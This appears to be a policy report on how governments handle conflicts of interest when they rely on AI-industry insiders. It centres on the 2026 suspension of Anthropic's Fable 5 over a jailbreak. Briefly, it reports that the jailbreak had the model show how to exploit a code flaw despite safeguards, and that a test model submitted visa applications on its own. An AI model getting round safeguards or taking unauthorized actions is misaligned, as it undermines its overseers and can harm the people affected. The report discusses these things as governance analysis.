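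At about 1 p.m. on June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

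The government went from Jassy's telephone call to a shutdown in little more than a day, too fast for an ordinary ethics review. Such a review would not have covered him anyway, because he held no government post and advised only informally. His call fits Acemoglu and colleagues' account of connections in a crisis.

### Who stood to gain or lose

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Fortune (2026) estimated in early June that Amazon's stake was worth $135 billion to $160 billion. A 5 percent fall in Anthropic's value would therefore have cost Amazon about $7 billion to $8 billion, which gave it a strong reason to keep quiet. But Amazon also had reasons to raise an alarm, since it develops its own AI models and runs data centers that hackers might attack. There is no evidence that either interest prompted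 Jassy's warning. Google also had mixed interests, since it owned about 14 percent of Anthropic and sold competing models.

The other companies that called are a bigger problem, because officials have not named them. A call from a security firm might have been a disinterested warning, but a rival developer would have been asking the government to shut down a competitor's best product. Some rivals benefited when Anthropic's customers rushed to switch to other models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That does not show that any rival asked for the order.

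Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the jailbreak as minor, because it had just filed to list its shares. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. After further tests, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5.

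This is better evidence than a company's assurance, because anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests on the other models. Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, received the report from Anthropic and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told Sy and Hudgins that many other experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted.

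Officials complained partly about Anthropic's attitude. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company at first refused to do anything about the report. A person close to Anthropic denied this. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

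Amazon's warning may not have been decisive. The NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release, according to The Washington Post. Anthropic had also added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and in February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using them.

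### What the public learned

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time. The likely basis was a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a license. Reporters obtained the letter, but Anthropic said it contained no details of the security concern. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with officials. On social media, White House adviser David Sacks described the source of the warning only as "a highly credible trusted partner" of Anthropic and the government, according to the Miami Herald.

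No published account mentions officials asking the callers to declare their interests. Amazon's stake was well known, but the other companies have not been publicly named, so nobody outside government can check their stakes.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the method in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be accurate, but the public heard it from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on the market. On June 26, Senator Budd's office (2026) had published a letter about reports that the administration had told the center to stop publishing its test results.

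### How this differs from buying vaccines

Warp Speed was buying vaccines. If Slaoui had favored GSK, the government would have overpaid for a vaccine or bought a worse one, but it would still have had the other vaccines. In an AI emergency, the government may have to stop a company from selling something. An adviser who favors her old company could leave the public exposed to a danger, and there may be no second program to make up for it.

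In an AI emergency, the adviser's company may also have caused the danger. If a developer's model has helped hackers and officials conclude that its safeguards were poor, the developer may face lawsuits, lost customers and new rules. An adviser from that company would therefore have a reason to play down the danger. Slaoui had no such reason in the pandemic, because GSK did not create the coronavirus. The developer's staff would also know the most about what went wrong, and they would have to fix it. The dollar-a-year men of the Second World War are a closer comparison than Slaoui, because the government had to restrict their industries as well as buy from them.

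Warp Speed could also spread its money across several companies, so it could help one without shutting out its competitors. When a government halts one AI developer, though, its rivals gain at once because customers look for a substitute. So a halt can be suspect whichever company the adviser has a stake in.

### An adviser with $20 million in one developer

Suppose an adviser owns $20 million of shares in developer A. Officials learn that the newest models from A and its rival, B, share a dangerous flaw. The figures below are invented and assume that a halted company loses business, some of which goes to its rival.

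| Government's decision | Change in A's share price | Effect on the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Halt neither | None | None |
| Halt A only | Down 10 percent | Loses $2 million |
| Halt B only | Up 4 percent | Gains $800,000 |
| Halt both | Down 7 percent | Loses $1.4 million |

The models are equally dangerous, but she is $2.8 million better off if the government halts B than if it halts A.

This matters even if she isn't corrupt. Suppose halting either model would cost the public $300 million and prevent an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. A halt is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 3 percent. If the true chance is 4 percent for each model, the government should halt both. But if her shares lead her to estimate 2 percent for A and 5 percent for B, she will recommend halting only B. Both estimates could look reasonable because nobody can measure such risks precisely.

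Recusing herself from decisions about A would not solve this, because she would still advise on B. Dividing her money equally between the two companies would not be enough either. If B's shares respond in the same way, halting either company would cost her $600,000 and halting both would cost her $1.4 million. She would have a reason to oppose any halt, even with no reason to favor one company over the other. Pham-Kanter's finding that ties to several companies made no detectable difference is therefore less reassuring in an AI emergency, where the choice is often between restricting the industry and leaving it alone.

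### Shares that are hard to sell

AI companies typically pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, only after a period of service. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any shares vest, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left after four months. If an employee takes leave to advise the government and her shares keep vesting, her financial stake in the company grows while she serves.

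Until recently, even vested Anthropic shares were hard to sell. Any transfer without the company's approval was void, according to Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. An official whose agency told her to sell would have needed approval from a company she might have to restrain.

Anthropic let staff sell some shares in early 2026 at a price that valued the company at $350 billion, but many kept theirs, according to SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026). By June, investors valued the company at $965 billion. Employees who held their shares through that rise might be as reluctant to sell as Slaoui was.

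Anthropic's listing on the stock market in November 2026 makes divestiture easier, but not immediately. Directors, officers, and current and former staff, except the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that these sales were capped at 10 percent of the group's locked-up securities. More shares become available on four dates between December 15 and February 2, bringing the total to about 1.6 billion. But agreements with the company or its underwriters restrict the sale of about 15.5 billion shares, including some that Anthropic has not yet issued, and most of the rest become available in stages over the following year. An employee who joined the government in December 2026 could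 therefore probably sell only a small part of her holding at first.

Once she can sell her shares, the tax may discourage her from doing so. If she sold $20 million of shares that had cost her almost nothing, she would owe about $4 million at a 20 percent rate. As a special government employee, the kind of appointee best suited to a short emergency, she could not defer the tax.

The listing also gives ethics officers a market price for valuing a holding. But it makes inside information more valuable, because someone who knows that the government will halt a model tomorrow could sell shares today or tip off a friend.

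### Jobs, secrets and beliefs

An adviser who sold her shares could still have a conflict of interest over her next job. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so someone who specializes in that work may expect to return to one of them. Hoping for such a job could make her lenient toward those companies, as similar hopes seem to have made some patent examiners. It could also make her strict, if developers pay well for people who have tested models rigorously for the government.

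An adviser from a frontier developer may also know about a weakness in its safeguards but be bound by a confidentiality agreement not to reveal it. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of vested shares unless they promised never to criticize the company. It dropped those terms after press reports. Even an ordinary agreement can make a cautious adviser consult a lawyer before answering a question, and officials may not have time to wait. In government, she may also learn the secrets of her former employer's rivals, and she will still know them when she returns to the company.

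Many AI researchers also have strong views about the danger of their own work. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. An official who believes that would tend to spare Anthropic and restrain its competitors. Owning Anthropic shares would create the same bias, and observers could not easily tell whether the belief or the shares had influenced the official. Officials who think AI safety warnings are exaggerated have the opposite bias. An emergency program that hired only from one company would probably include only one of these views.

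### How AI companies influence policy

Researchers have studied AI companies' influence much less than drug companies'. For a 2024 study of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Experts mentioned companies' power to set the agenda in 15 of the interviews and control of information in nine. Because the interviews record how experts think influence works, they can't establish how often it changes a decision.

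Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Sacks has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks thinks the company exaggerates the danger of AI to obtain rules that suit it. The June order fits that theory poorly, because the government took the danger seriously and Anthropic lost access to its own product. But a company can want regulation in general and still oppose a particular rule.

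In the aftermath, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. These are sensible criteria, and the first would have been useful on June 12. But Anthropic hopes the scale will become a basis for industry-wide rules, and a high score could lead to the drafting companies' own products being taken off the market.

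Some specialists want the government's decisions to be more independent of companies. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, called the process "very ad hoc" in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

### Insiders as witnesses

Some of the bluntest warnings about AI companies come from their own staff. When Coxon resigned in September 2026, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that its staff believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. That July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development.

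These people spoke against their apparent financial interests. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He still had a stake in OpenAI, which might gain from damage to Anthropic, but he criticized both companies. He also volunteered that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which makes him more credible.

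A government that excluded everyone with industry ties would lose such witnesses. Amazon's researchers were insiders too, and the company reported their finding despite its large stake in Anthropic. Their warning also shows that a source can speak against its interests and still misjudge how serious a problem is. If officials had asked an independent tester to try the method on older models, they might have learned within hours that it added little to what attackers could already do.

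People who warn about AI in general may also be less than candid about their own company. Anthropic has been among the most vocal in warning about AI, and it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process, but it objected when the government used its powers against Fable. It seems to have had good grounds, but it would have had a financial reason to object even if the jailbreak had been serious.

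Former employees have fewer reasons to protect a company, though their knowledge soon goes out of date. Coxon could explain how developers train models and what their staff fear. If the emergency involved a model released after he left, officials would still need people who could examine its weights and logs. Most of those people would work for the model's developer and own shares in the company.

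## How have governments handled AI insiders in public posts so far?

Governments have given AI insiders public posts both before and since the Fable order, mostly to set policy or test models rather than to manage an emergency. In the United States, an investor who kept more than 400 holdings in companies with ties to AI advised the president for fourteen months. A researcher who had reportedly given up valuable Anthropic stock to run the federal testing center lost that job within days.

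### David Sacks's terms

In December 2024 Donald Trump chose David Sacks, an early PayPal executive who later co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. According to press reports cited in a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), Sacks did not want to give up Craft or work for the government full-time, so the incoming administration scaled the job back. He said he would split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley.

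The White House made him a special government employee, so, unlike Slaoui, he was subject to section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law. He sold some of his conflicting holdings and got waivers for others.

Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks (Weiss, 2025). They had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and Sacks had also held shares in the exchange Coinbase and the brokerage Robinhood. He kept stakes in private cryptocurrency companies through Craft, and those stakes are much harder to sell.

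On March 5, 2025, White House counsel David Warrington gave Sacks a waiver for "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted by The Lever. Such matters affect a whole industry, as a regulation does. Under that wording, Sacks could help write rules for every company that issues digital dollars, but he could not work on a license for a company he partly owned.

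The waiver was the kind open to any federal employee, so Warrington had to find that Sacks's remaining interest was too small to be likely to affect his work. He based this on the private cryptocurrency stakes making up less than 3.8 percent of Sacks's investments. Federal regulations allow that comparison, which makes some sense because a very rich man has less reason to care about any one holding. But the stakes could still be worth a lot. Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, put Sacks's net worth at an estimated $2 billion. If his investments came to that much, 3.8 percent would be $76 million, more than seven times Slaoui's stake in GSK.

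Outsiders could not check the figure, because Sacks's financial disclosure was confidential and the waiver did not give a total. In May 2025, Warren asked the Office of Government Ethics for the total and asked whether the office had supported the waiver. The White House had written only that it had consulted the office and made the decision itself. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the waiver.

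The White House issued Sacks a second waiver, for AI, in June 2025, and had to make the same finding about his AI investments. Sacks had sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio. That count may overstate the conflict, since a great many software companies used AI in some way by 2025. The value of his stakes and how much AI policy could change it would be more informative, but neither is public.

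### Was Sacks's arrangement defensible?

Sacks had stakes in hundreds of companies, so he probably had more reason to favor the industry as a whole than any one firm, and the waivers let him work on industry-wide policy. In December 2025, for example, Trump signed an executive order, which Sacks had helped shape, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered onerous. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure, and Craft's companies probably stood to gain from it too.

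The investments may not have produced the advice. Sacks has long favored light regulation, and an adviser with the same views but no such investments would probably have recommended the same order. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, fought the order and told NPR that his "bigger problem" with Sacks was Sacks's judgment rather than his conflicts of interest.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Every section 208 waiver permits something that would otherwise be a crime, so the comparison is less damning than it sounds. Her better argument was that the White House had not done a rigorous, objective analysis. The White House could have answered that criticism by publishing the value of the assets Sacks kept.

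Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. This is plausible, since many AI companies gained value quickly after he took office. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had found he had no conflicts. That claim is hard to reconcile with the waivers, since an official needs one only if he has a conflicting interest. He may have meant that the office considered his remaining interests too small to matter.

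Shontell, the editor of Fortune, thought it unlikely that a man as rich as Sacks had gone to Washington to enrich himself. She preferred an experienced investor to someone like the late Senator Orrin Hatch, who in 2018 had asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money. Sacks told her that Washington's think-tank intellectuals "don't have a feel for how the technology industry really works". That is partly true, but the government could also have looked for an experienced investor who was willing to leave his firm. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also defended Sacks, but both ran AI companies that his advice affected.

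### The 130 days

Critics also accused Sacks of serving more than the 130 days a year allowed for a special government employee. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, counted 165 business days from the start of his service to the day lawmakers began an inquiry. Another 127 passed before he said he had used up his time, for a total of 292.

The limit applies only to days he worked, though. There are about 250 business days in a year, so someone who worked half of them, roughly the schedule Sacks had described, would serve about 125, just under the limit. But part of a day counts as a full day, so an adviser who takes White House calls on his days in California could easily go over. His calendar might show whether he did, but it is not public. As the Revolving Door Project points out, special government employees largely keep their own count,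 and no one has the job of removing those who exceed the limit.

If Sacks exceeded the limit, the White House should have treated him as a regular employee, which would have made it much harder for him to remain a partner at Craft.

Like Sacks, Musk was a technology executive who held great power in a temporary post. Musk, whose companies included xAI, led the administration's cost-cutting drive as a special government employee from January to May 2025. His disclosure report was also confidential, and the White House said he would recuse himself if a conflict arose. In July the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, but this is poor evidence of favoritism because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI got contracts of the same size. Both Sacks and Musk had influence across many agencies, which is unusual for a temporary expert.

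Sacks left the post on March 26, 2026. The day before, Trump had announced that Sacks would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council is an advisory committee, so Sacks became eligible for a waiver based on the government's need for him, which was not available to him in his White House job.

His departure left few people in the White House with a background in AI. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, the leading figures on AI policy by June were Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both from finance, and chief of staff Susie Wiles, a political strategist. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser from Silicon Valley, was about to leave, as was the head of policy for the National Cyber Director. So when the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable, most of the senior officials involved had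 no known stake in a developer, but they had little technical experience to help them judge what companies told them.

### Collin Burns and the testing center

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISSI, its testing center. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, so he knew how two of the main developers built and tested their models. He reportedly gave up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job. This probably cost him a lot of money, because investors more than doubled their valuation of the company in the first half of the year.

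According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the Washington Post reported that the government asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), saying that Burns was still going through the hiring process when it chose Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

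The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started work, but not necessarily on why he left, since the department gave no reason. The Post's explanation fits the circumstances. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides were in court.

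A neutral ethics officer might have had concerns about Burns too. Under federal impartiality rules, an employee should generally stay out of matters involving a company he worked for within the past year if a reasonable person would question his fairness, unless his agency authorizes him to take part. The head of CAISSI could hardly ignore Anthropic's models, but a deputy could have handled them for a year, or the department could have given Burns written permission. None of the published accounts mentions either option.

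The White House reportedly objected to where Burns had worked, which selling his stock could not change. The objection may have reflected concern about his loyalties or beliefs, or simply hostility to Anthropic. Whatever the reason, the next researcher whom the government asks to give up shares worth millions will know that doing so may not be enough to keep the job.

Fall's appointment carried less risk of a conflict of interest. He had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, and before that had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who heads CAISSI's parent agency, took over as acting director.

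Raman was still in charge four months later. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. Kratsios is a former executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers.

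Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. The more serious problem for now is that the center no longer publishes its results, so outsiders can't compare what its testers found with what officials decided. The work has continued. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under a voluntary process.

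### Ian Hogarth in Britain

Britain had less trouble with its AI insider. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the Foundation Model Taskforce, a £100 million effort to study the safety of the most capable AI models. The government modeled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, and Hogarth, like Kate Bingham, was a venture capitalist who reported to the prime minister. He had invested in more than 50 AI companies and co-wrote an annual survey of the field. Two months before his appointment, he had called in a Financial Times essay for slowing the race to build "God-like AI".

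The government announced that Hogarth had agreed to several precautions, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. He did not have to leave the industry and remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm that invests in European start-ups.

The sale was narrow. Many start-ups build products on foundation models, and a public body that finds those models unsafe could hurt these companies too. But the government required Hogarth to sell the holdings most directly affected by his work, and it said so on the day it announced his appointment. By contrast, the public learned of Patrick Vallance's GSK shares only when a newspaper found them. The announcement about Hogarth did not list the companies or the amounts, so the public had to trust the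 department to judge correctly which holdings he needed to sell.

Hogarth stayed on as chair when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) later that year. His holdings do not seem to have caused a controversy like the one over Vallance's, partly because he had less power than Bingham or Slaoui. The taskforce tested models and paid for research, but it did not buy products worth billions from the companies it studied, and it could not take a model off the market.

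Britain also hired insiders as full-time staff under the institute's chair. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, became chief technology officer. These appointments are closer to what a government would need in an emergency, because a part-time chair doesn't test models himself.

### Executives in uniform and engineers on leave

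In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, which let them serve without leaving their companies. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Each was to serve about 120 hours a year, or three working weeks, in a unit called Detachment 201.

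The executives kept their jobs and did not have to sell their shares. The Army said they would not share information with their companies or work on projects that could benefit them or their companies financially. That promise mostly repeated existing law. Section 202 of title 18 treats reserve officers who are on active duty only for training as special government employees, so they are subject to section 208, which covers their employers' financial interests as well as their own.

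The arrangement has the same gap as the one for the dollar-a-year men. A reservist from an AI developer is not allowed to advise the Army on buying his company's model, but he may be able to advise it to use more AI in general, which would help every developer. He also learns what the Army wants to buy, and he still knows it when he returns to his company.

Within days of the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The timing looked bad, but contracts of that size usually take months to arrange, and there is no evidence that Weil was involved. The Army could make such suspicions easier to dismiss by publishing a list of the subjects each officer must avoid.

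The US Tech Force is aimed at less senior people. The federal personnel office announced it in December 2025 and planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. Technology companies signed up as partners, and some of their experienced managers could take leave to join.

These recruits are federal employees, so section 208 applies to them in full. They can usually keep shares in a company if they stay out of matters that affect it. Unvested shares also count as an interest.

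Section 208 also covers the interests of any organization with which an official has an "arrangement concerning prospective employment", such as a right to return to an old job. A manager on leave from OpenAI with that right therefore can't help an agency decide whether to buy OpenAI's products, even if she has sold all her OpenAI stock.

For most of the Tech Force this is a minor inconvenience. An agency that wants a better benefits website can give the OpenAI contract to someone else. It would be a bigger problem in an emergency involving an OpenAI model, when the engineer on leave might be the only person at the agency who had worked on the model.

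### Staff with ties to philanthropy

Some of the fiercest disputes over AI insiders have been about people with no known shares in an AI company. Critics object to who funded these people's work and to the beliefs they share with those funders about the dangers of AI.

Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan, a leading CSET researcher.

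Buchanan came on loan from Georgetown under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. In the White House, he helped devise limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. Moskovitz had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

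Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that such staff might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders". Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was also paying, through a group called Horizon, for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

The case that Buchanan had a financial conflict is weak. The donor's money passed through a foundation and a think tank before reaching a researcher, and the donor had invested in Anthropic separately. The foundation began funding CSET two years before Anthropic existed. Chip controls also helped American developers in general, and Anthropic had not yet released a product when the government imposed them in October 2022. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had hired AI experts under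 the same law.

Section 208 covers people on loan like Buchanan. It would have counted Georgetown's financial interests as his, but not those of Georgetown's donors. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He could no longer profit from it personally, but a large charity that funds AI policy work now had a stake in an AI company.

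Cruz's complaint is more persuasive if it is about beliefs. As the Washington Examiner acknowledges, donors often support people who already agree with them. A foundation can therefore change policy without telling anyone what to think, by paying for many people with one view of AI risk to be available when the government is hiring. An official hired this way may be sincere and right. But if most of the available experts come from the same network, the government may not hear from people who think the danger is smaller or different.

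Paul Christiano's appointment tested how far the usual remedies can answer this objection. In April 2024 the Biden administration made him head of AI safety at the center that is now CAISI. He had worked at OpenAI, and he gave up his seat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. The press had already reported that some government scientists opposed him, mainly because of his links to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have heavily funded work to reduce AI risk. Leaving the trust removed a formal tie to Anthropic, but no resignation or sale of assets would have satisfied people who objected to his views.

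### The task force of October 2026

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a new group to oversee AI policy, called the Super Intelligence Force after the administration's preferred term for AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter and began 120 days of work on October 15. It should therefore finish in mid-February 2027.

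Neither Jay Clayton, the chair of Trump's AI task force, nor Andrew Ferguson came from an AI developer. The other two leaders have closer ties to the industry, and Sacks is also a member, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

| Official | Government post | Background or tie | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Lawyer; former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission | Chairs the task force; helps run a group on companies' safety pledges |
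| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Lawyer | Helps lead the task force |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office | Former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI | Seeks the views of energy, manufacturing, security and finance companies |
| Emil Michael | Undersecretary of Defense | Former Uber executive; held xAI shares until January 2026 | Building a system for AI companies to report incidents |
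| David Sacks | Co-chair of the president's science council | Co-founder of Craft Ventures | Member |

Michael could have avoided a question about a conflict of interest by selling his xAI shares earlier. He had been in charge of the Pentagon's research and engineering for seven months when he received a certificate of divestiture on December 18, 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*. The certificate let him defer the tax on selling the shares. On December 22 the Pentagon announced an agreement to use xAI's technology, and in January he sold his stake for about $24 million. The certificate shows that the ethics office knew about the shares and that he had agreed to sell them. Keeping them until January was lawful if he stayed out of xAI's dealings with the Pentagon, but the dates alone don't establish whether he did.

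His new task is sensitive. The reporting system is supposed to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, so whoever runs it will learn about every developer's weaknesses. The task force's leaders have told companies they will not tolerate late reports. One of the task force's first concerns was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

Choosing leaders from outside the AI companies shifts some of the conflicts of interest to their advisers. The task force has asked the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs, for a report on the risks of AI, including cybersecurity, biological threats and "model control and accountability". Only one of the first members Trump named to the council was a university scientist, the physicist John Martinis, according to the American Institute of Physics. The others included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta,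 Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz, Larry Ellison of Oracle, and Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells chips to most AI developers.

The council's members understand the industry, and their ties to it are well known, so readers of the report can make some allowance for them. The council also has no power to decide anything. But although the members' companies compete with one another, strict rules on controlling AI models would affect them all, and averaging the members' opinions would not cancel out that shared interest. The White House said it would appoint more members, and a few AI safety specialists with no stake in a developer would help.

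The task force also plans to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). These groups can explain how AI affects them, but few can tell whether a model's safeguards work. Inside the government, the people who can are mainly at CAISSI and the intelligence agencies, which Clayton oversees.

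The administration also expects companies to police themselves. Kupor told Curi that fixed rules would soon be outdated, and he and other officials believe that outside audits and reports to company boards can have serious consequences under securities law. On December 3 the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Those auditors may know more than the task force about how each company controls its models, but the companies will pay them.

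## How could a government use developers' expertise without giving them the decision?

In an AI emergency, a developer's staff may be the only people who can search a model's logs or explain how its safeguards work, but someone else can still decide whether the model stays on the market. Governments can separate these roles in several ways, but most take weeks or months to set up, so they help only if officials have prepared them beforehand.

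### The insider as a witness

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, can hear from experts whom it needs but cannot treat as impartial. Under a policy adopted in December 2024 (EMA, 2024), people who work for a drug company, advise one on general matters or own shares in one normally can't take part in the agency's scientific work. When the few people who know a subject have such ties, the agency may invite one as an "expert witness", who gives written or oral testimony but takes no part in the committee's discussions, deliberations or conclusions. A witness who testifies orally about a particular drug attends only the part of the meeting that the company attends, and the company may also question the witness.

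EU lawmakers kept the same standards for EMA's Emergency Task Force, which deals with medicines in public health crises. Slaoui could not have joined such a body while he owned GSK shares. Even if he had sold them, he could not have chaired it, because a chair must not have held a drug company post in the previous three years and he had just left Moderna's board. He could still have testified about how to manufacture vaccines.

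A government can arrange testimony quickly, because a witness doesn't have to sell investments or wait for a waiver. In an AI emergency, the developer's engineers could describe the failure, show officials the logs and explain which repairs they had tried within hours. They would leave before officials discussed what to do.

Hearing developers as witnesses and then deciding without them fails if none of the remaining officials can tell whether the testimony was right. EMA's committees can compare testimony with the trial data that companies must submit, but officials asking about a new AI model may have nothing to compare it with. They should also expect testimony to favor the witness's employer, as it tends to at FDA meetings when speakers have financial ties. It is therefore better to ask developers which accounts used a dangerous method than whether the model is safe, because someone can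 check the first answer.

The European Medicines Agency's three-year rule would suit AI less well than drugs. Former drug company employees who join the agency's committees can't help evaluate their old company's products until three years after they left. An AI researcher whose three years ended in December 2026 would have left her company in late 2023, so she would have no inside knowledge of its current models. But she could assess other companies' models from the start, and she could testify about her former employer at any time.

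### A panel independent of AI companies

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the law's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members serve for two years, and the Commission publishes their names, résumés and declarations of interest. Companies have seats on a separate body, the Advisory Forum, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

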